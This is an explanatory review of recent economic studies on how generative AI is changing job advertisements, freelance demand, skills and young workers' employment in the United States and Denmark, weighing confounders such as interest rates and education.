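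AI is also unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because average exposure stopped rising in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release. It then declined through 2023 and partly recovered. The study has no group of employers unaffected by AI for comparison.

The mix of advertisements accounted for 71 percent of the change in senior jobs, while all three parts of the change mattered for junior jobs. People looking for a first job may therefore find fewer openings in some kinds of work and different tasks in those that remain.

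*How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills* (Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) examines skills instead of tasks. It uses about seven million job advertisements from 595 American public companies to compare roles that began to ask for generative AI skills with roles that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. Social skills' share of all the skills listed fell by 3.4 percent in the AI roles relative to the others, and the share of cognitive skills did not detectably change. These results don't match the common expectation that AI will take over analysis and leave workers with more teamwork and negotiation.

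The number of social skills listed in these advertisements stayed the same, but their share of all listed skills fell because employers added other skills, mainly in finance, human resources and law. If an advertisement lists 30 skills and one of them is social, adding a legal skill reduces the social share from 3.3 to 3.2 percent, although the job needs as much social skill as before.

Employers mostly added these skills to non-managerial jobs outside finance, human resources and legal departments. Gulati and colleagues think this is because AI lets employees do administrative work that they used to pass to specialists. If the cause were a greater need for coordination, the skills would probably have been added more often to managers' jobs. If they are right, tasks have moved between occupations, and the specialists may have less to do. The study measures the content of continuing roles,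 not how many people firms hired for them, so it cannot show whether firms then employed fewer specialists.

### Which tasks clients buy from freelancers

Freelance markets may respond faster than payrolls, because a client can buy a single task and stop buying it without dismissing anyone. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), researchers at OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork, sorted the work that people do with ChatGPT and the work that clients advertise on Upwork into the same 63 categories. Content writing made up 14.5 percent of the ChatGPT conversations they sampled but only 1.3 percent of Upwork advertisements.

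If people use ChatGPT instead of freelancers, the categories most common in ChatGPT relative to Upwork should have lost share on Upwork. Between early 2023 and late 2025, 43 of the 63 categories fitted this pattern, either losing share where ChatGPT use was relatively high or gaining share where it was relatively low. Of the rest, six gained share despite high use, and 14 lost share despite low use.

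However, ChatGPT use is an incomplete measure of AI use. Web development's share of Upwork advertisements fell by about two percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, more than any other category's, although web development is rare in ChatGPT conversations. Programmers often use specialised coding tools, so AI could have reduced demand for web developers without affecting the ChatGPT figures.

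Shares also have a missing-intercept problem, because they always add up to 100 percent and so don't show whether the total rose or fell. The share of advertisements for video and animation work grew by about a third. But Chin and colleagues report that content-writing advertisements fell at more than twice the rate of all advertisements, which implies that the total was falling too. If the total fell by a quarter, the number of video and animation advertisements stayed about the same.

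Clients also changed how they combine tasks. Chin and colleagues divided Upwork's projects into more than 400 standard tasks and recorded which pairs clients rarely requested together before generative AI. Advertisements that ask for AI skills or tools contain slightly more tasks than other advertisements. They also contain more of these rare pairs, even when compared with advertisements that have a similar number of tasks. For example, a client who once hired a writer and a video editor might now ask one person to do both. This is direct evidence that the boundaries between jobs are changing, at least on Upwork.

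Clients advertised fixed-price budgets about 52 percent higher for AI-related projects than for other projects of the same type posted in the same month. They may have paid different amounts, and the AI-related projects may take longer, so the higher budgets are weak evidence that AI has raised the value of an hour's work.

### Whether firms replaced freelancers with AI

Spending data can show whether the firms that buy AI are the ones that stop hiring freelancers. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used company payments made through Ramp, an expense management platform, from 2021 to 2025. The sample was firms that paid for freelancers through online platforms in both the first and second quarters of 2022. The freelance platforms' share of all spending fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share rose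 from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that used the freelance platforms in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

Some of this fall would have happened without AI. The sample leaves out firms that began hiring freelancers after early 2022, so it includes customers the platforms lost but not those they gained. AI spending also rose by more than five times as much as freelance spending fell, so most of the increase cannot have been money moved from freelancers to AI.

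Stevens therefore compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had relied on them less. The heaviest users cut the freelance share of their spending by 15 percentage points more than the lightest users, and raised the AI share by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that the heaviest users spent an extra three cents on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance work, although dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about five cents. The estimate for the next group of firms was 30 cents.

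These figures do not show that AI does a dollar's worth of freelance work for a few cents, because a firm may have cancelled the project or given it to its own employees, whose time the calculation leaves out. Stevens also notes that the data omit other costs of using AI, such as paying engineers to maintain it.

The comparison is also weak because a firm that happened to be paying for a large freelance project in early 2022 would count as a heavy user, and its spending would probably have fallen afterwards with or without AI. Stevens notes that the heaviest users' freelance spending had been even higher at the end of 2021, so it may already have been declining. The study shows lower demand for platform freelancers among these firms but, as Stevens acknowledges, it does not show that total demand for labour fell.

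### Young workers in American payrolls

The best-known evidence on employment comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed the same set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores and divided the ranking into five groups.

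Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups rose by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The same calculation gave a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

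About half of the gap between the exposed and less exposed jobs comes from growth in the less exposed ones. The exposed jobs employed 57 percent of 22- to 25-year-olds in 2022, so their decline reduced the age group's total employment by about 6 percent. Growth in the less exposed jobs offset about two-thirds of that, and total employment fell by 1.9 percent.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. Young workers who already had such jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. Base pay changed little for new recruits and for people who stayed in their jobs, though the data exclude bonuses and shares. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that employers are slow to change wages, or that automating easy tasks may have raised pay while automating expert tasks lowered it, as in Autor and Thompson's model.

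Payroll records do not list the tasks workers do, so they cannot show directly whether work shifted between tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of how people use its Claude models, which distinguish conversations in which the user hands a task over to AI (delegation) from those in which the user works on it with AI (collaboration). Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations with one standard deviation more delegation, holding collaboration and total use constant. Collaboration had no clear link with young workers' employment, but it was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers in their forties.

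One would expect this pattern if AI displaces beginners from tasks and helps experienced workers with theirs. The evidence is not conclusive, because software has to guess the occupation from the conversation, and occupations where people hand tasks over to AI may differ in other ways.

### Interest rates, overhiring and education

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and many technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Either could have reduced hiring in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The table shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell short of growth in the least exposed fifth, at firms the researchers could follow from 2018.

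| Occupations compared | Difference in growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All | −17.9 |
| With similar sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| With similar amounts of remote work | −15.2 |
| With similar shares of graduates | −9.1 |
| Similar in all three respects | −8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap between jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. The measure of sensitivity to interest rates is imperfect because it uses pre-2020 data and mainly reflects goods-producing industries. But occupations such as construction are sensitive to interest rates and little exposed to AI, so higher rates should have hurt many of the less exposed jobs. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked.

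Overhiring by technology firms can explain only part of the pattern. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the result, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly. Employment of young people in exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to other jobs during the pandemic and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022, and the other 17 took employment in exposed jobs below its 2018 and 2019 level relative to other jobs.

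Researchers disagree about how much remote work explains the link with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Lambert and Schindler found a much weaker link in online profiles and job advertisements once they allowed for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow the same method with payroll data and still found a link.

Education is the most serious difficulty. Allowing for the share of graduates halves the estimate. In a second sample, of firms followed from 2021, it leaves a difference of only 5.9 points, which is not statistically significant. Perhaps graduates had other problems, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may have reduced demand for what universities teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's effect. These explanations are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates.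 However, exposed jobs also did worse among occupations that employ few graduates, so education is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The size of the gap may not apply to the whole country either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The gaps were similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. The results differed mainly in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs for young people grew faster than others in the survey data. A change in how the survey's weights allow for migration may explain some of the difference.

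### Firms that adopted chatbots in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) observed both which Danish employers promoted AI and how employment changed. They surveyed workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers and teachers, and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. The later of two surveys, from late 2024, had about 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces.

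In the surveys, 85 percent of workers who used chatbots said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17 percent of users whose employers had promoted AI had entirely new tasks, compared with about 8 percent of users whose employers had not. About a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI's work or dealing with ethics and compliance. Some people who did not use chatbots also had new work, such as teachers who had to deal with homework written by AI.

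Earnings and hours hardly changed in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users in the same occupation, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024, they could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent on either earnings or hours. The Danish results are therefore clear evidence that work shifted between tasks without a measurable change in adopting firms' demand for labour.

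Young people's employment in several exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it fell no more in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than in others. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that chatbot adoption could explain at most 0.14 percentage points of the roughly 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment, or less than a quarter.

That limit assumes that AI had no effect on workplaces that did not encourage its use. Where employers took no initiative, 41 percent of workers had still used a chatbot at work, compared with 76 percent where employers encouraged it but provided no tools or training. The comparison is therefore between workplaces with more and less AI use, so it probably understates the effect of using AI compared with not using it.

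Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge the missing intercept and use three pieces of evidence to judge how large it could be. First, the 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20 percent of all hours and earnings in Denmark. Second, in their labour market model, firms that adopt AI affect other firms by expanding, shrinking or changing pay, but the adopting firms did none of these. Third, 99.5 percent of non-users said that AI had not affected their earnings.

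Together, these checks make a large effect on existing workers unlikely. They are less informative about people trying to enter an occupation. The survey covered people who already had jobs, so it excluded those whom employers had decided not to hire. The model also leaves out firms that cut hiring because they expect to use AI later.

### Why the American and Danish results differ

The two studies make different comparisons, so both can be correct. If every law firm hired 10 percent fewer trainees because its partners expected AI to do the trainees' work, comparing law with nursing would show the fall, as the American study does for exposed jobs, but comparing law firms that use AI with those that do not would show no difference. The results would look the same if a weak economy had caused the cuts. The Danish result therefore counts against the idea that firms stopped hiring young people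 because chatbots had already replaced them, but it cannot separate expectations about AI from causes unrelated to it.

The dates also differ. The Danish records end in December 2024, and the American gap widened considerably after that, as AI systems became better at completing whole tasks without help. But timing cannot fully explain the contrast, because the gap in the American payroll data had already reached 13 points by 2024.

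Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not repeat the Danish test because they could not identify which of ADP's clients used AI. They compared states instead, and found that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell furthest, by about 19 percent, in the states where people used Claude most. They also compared jobs within the same firm and month, and those estimates point in the same direction as the main result, but their precision depends on which firms the researchers include.

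### Total employment and pay

None of the employment data show a fall in total demand for labour. Employment in the ADP sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the 11 percent fall in their employment in exposed occupations amounts to at most about 0.6 percent of all jobs. Growth elsewhere could easily offset a loss of that size. The totals cannot show whether employment would have grown faster without AI.

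Unemployment shows a similar pattern. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, the American unemployment rate has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. This is evidence against widespread dismissals caused by AI. It is weaker evidence about hiring, because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last occupation, which leaves out graduates who have never had a job.

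Average pay can mislead in the same way. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings rose in highly exposed American occupations after ChatGPT's release. AI may have made these workers more valuable, but average pay also rises when firms hire fewer beginners. If a firm has nine experienced workers on $80,000 and one beginner on $40,000, average pay is $76,000. If the beginner leaves and the firm hires no replacement, the average rises to $80,000 without anyone getting a raise.

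American survey data also show signs of the changes in tasks that Humlum and Vestergaard found in Denmark. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) found that since large language models arrived, workers with high exposure to AI have become less likely to find or change jobs, with larger declines than for other workers. These workers have also become more likely than others to change activities within their existing jobs.
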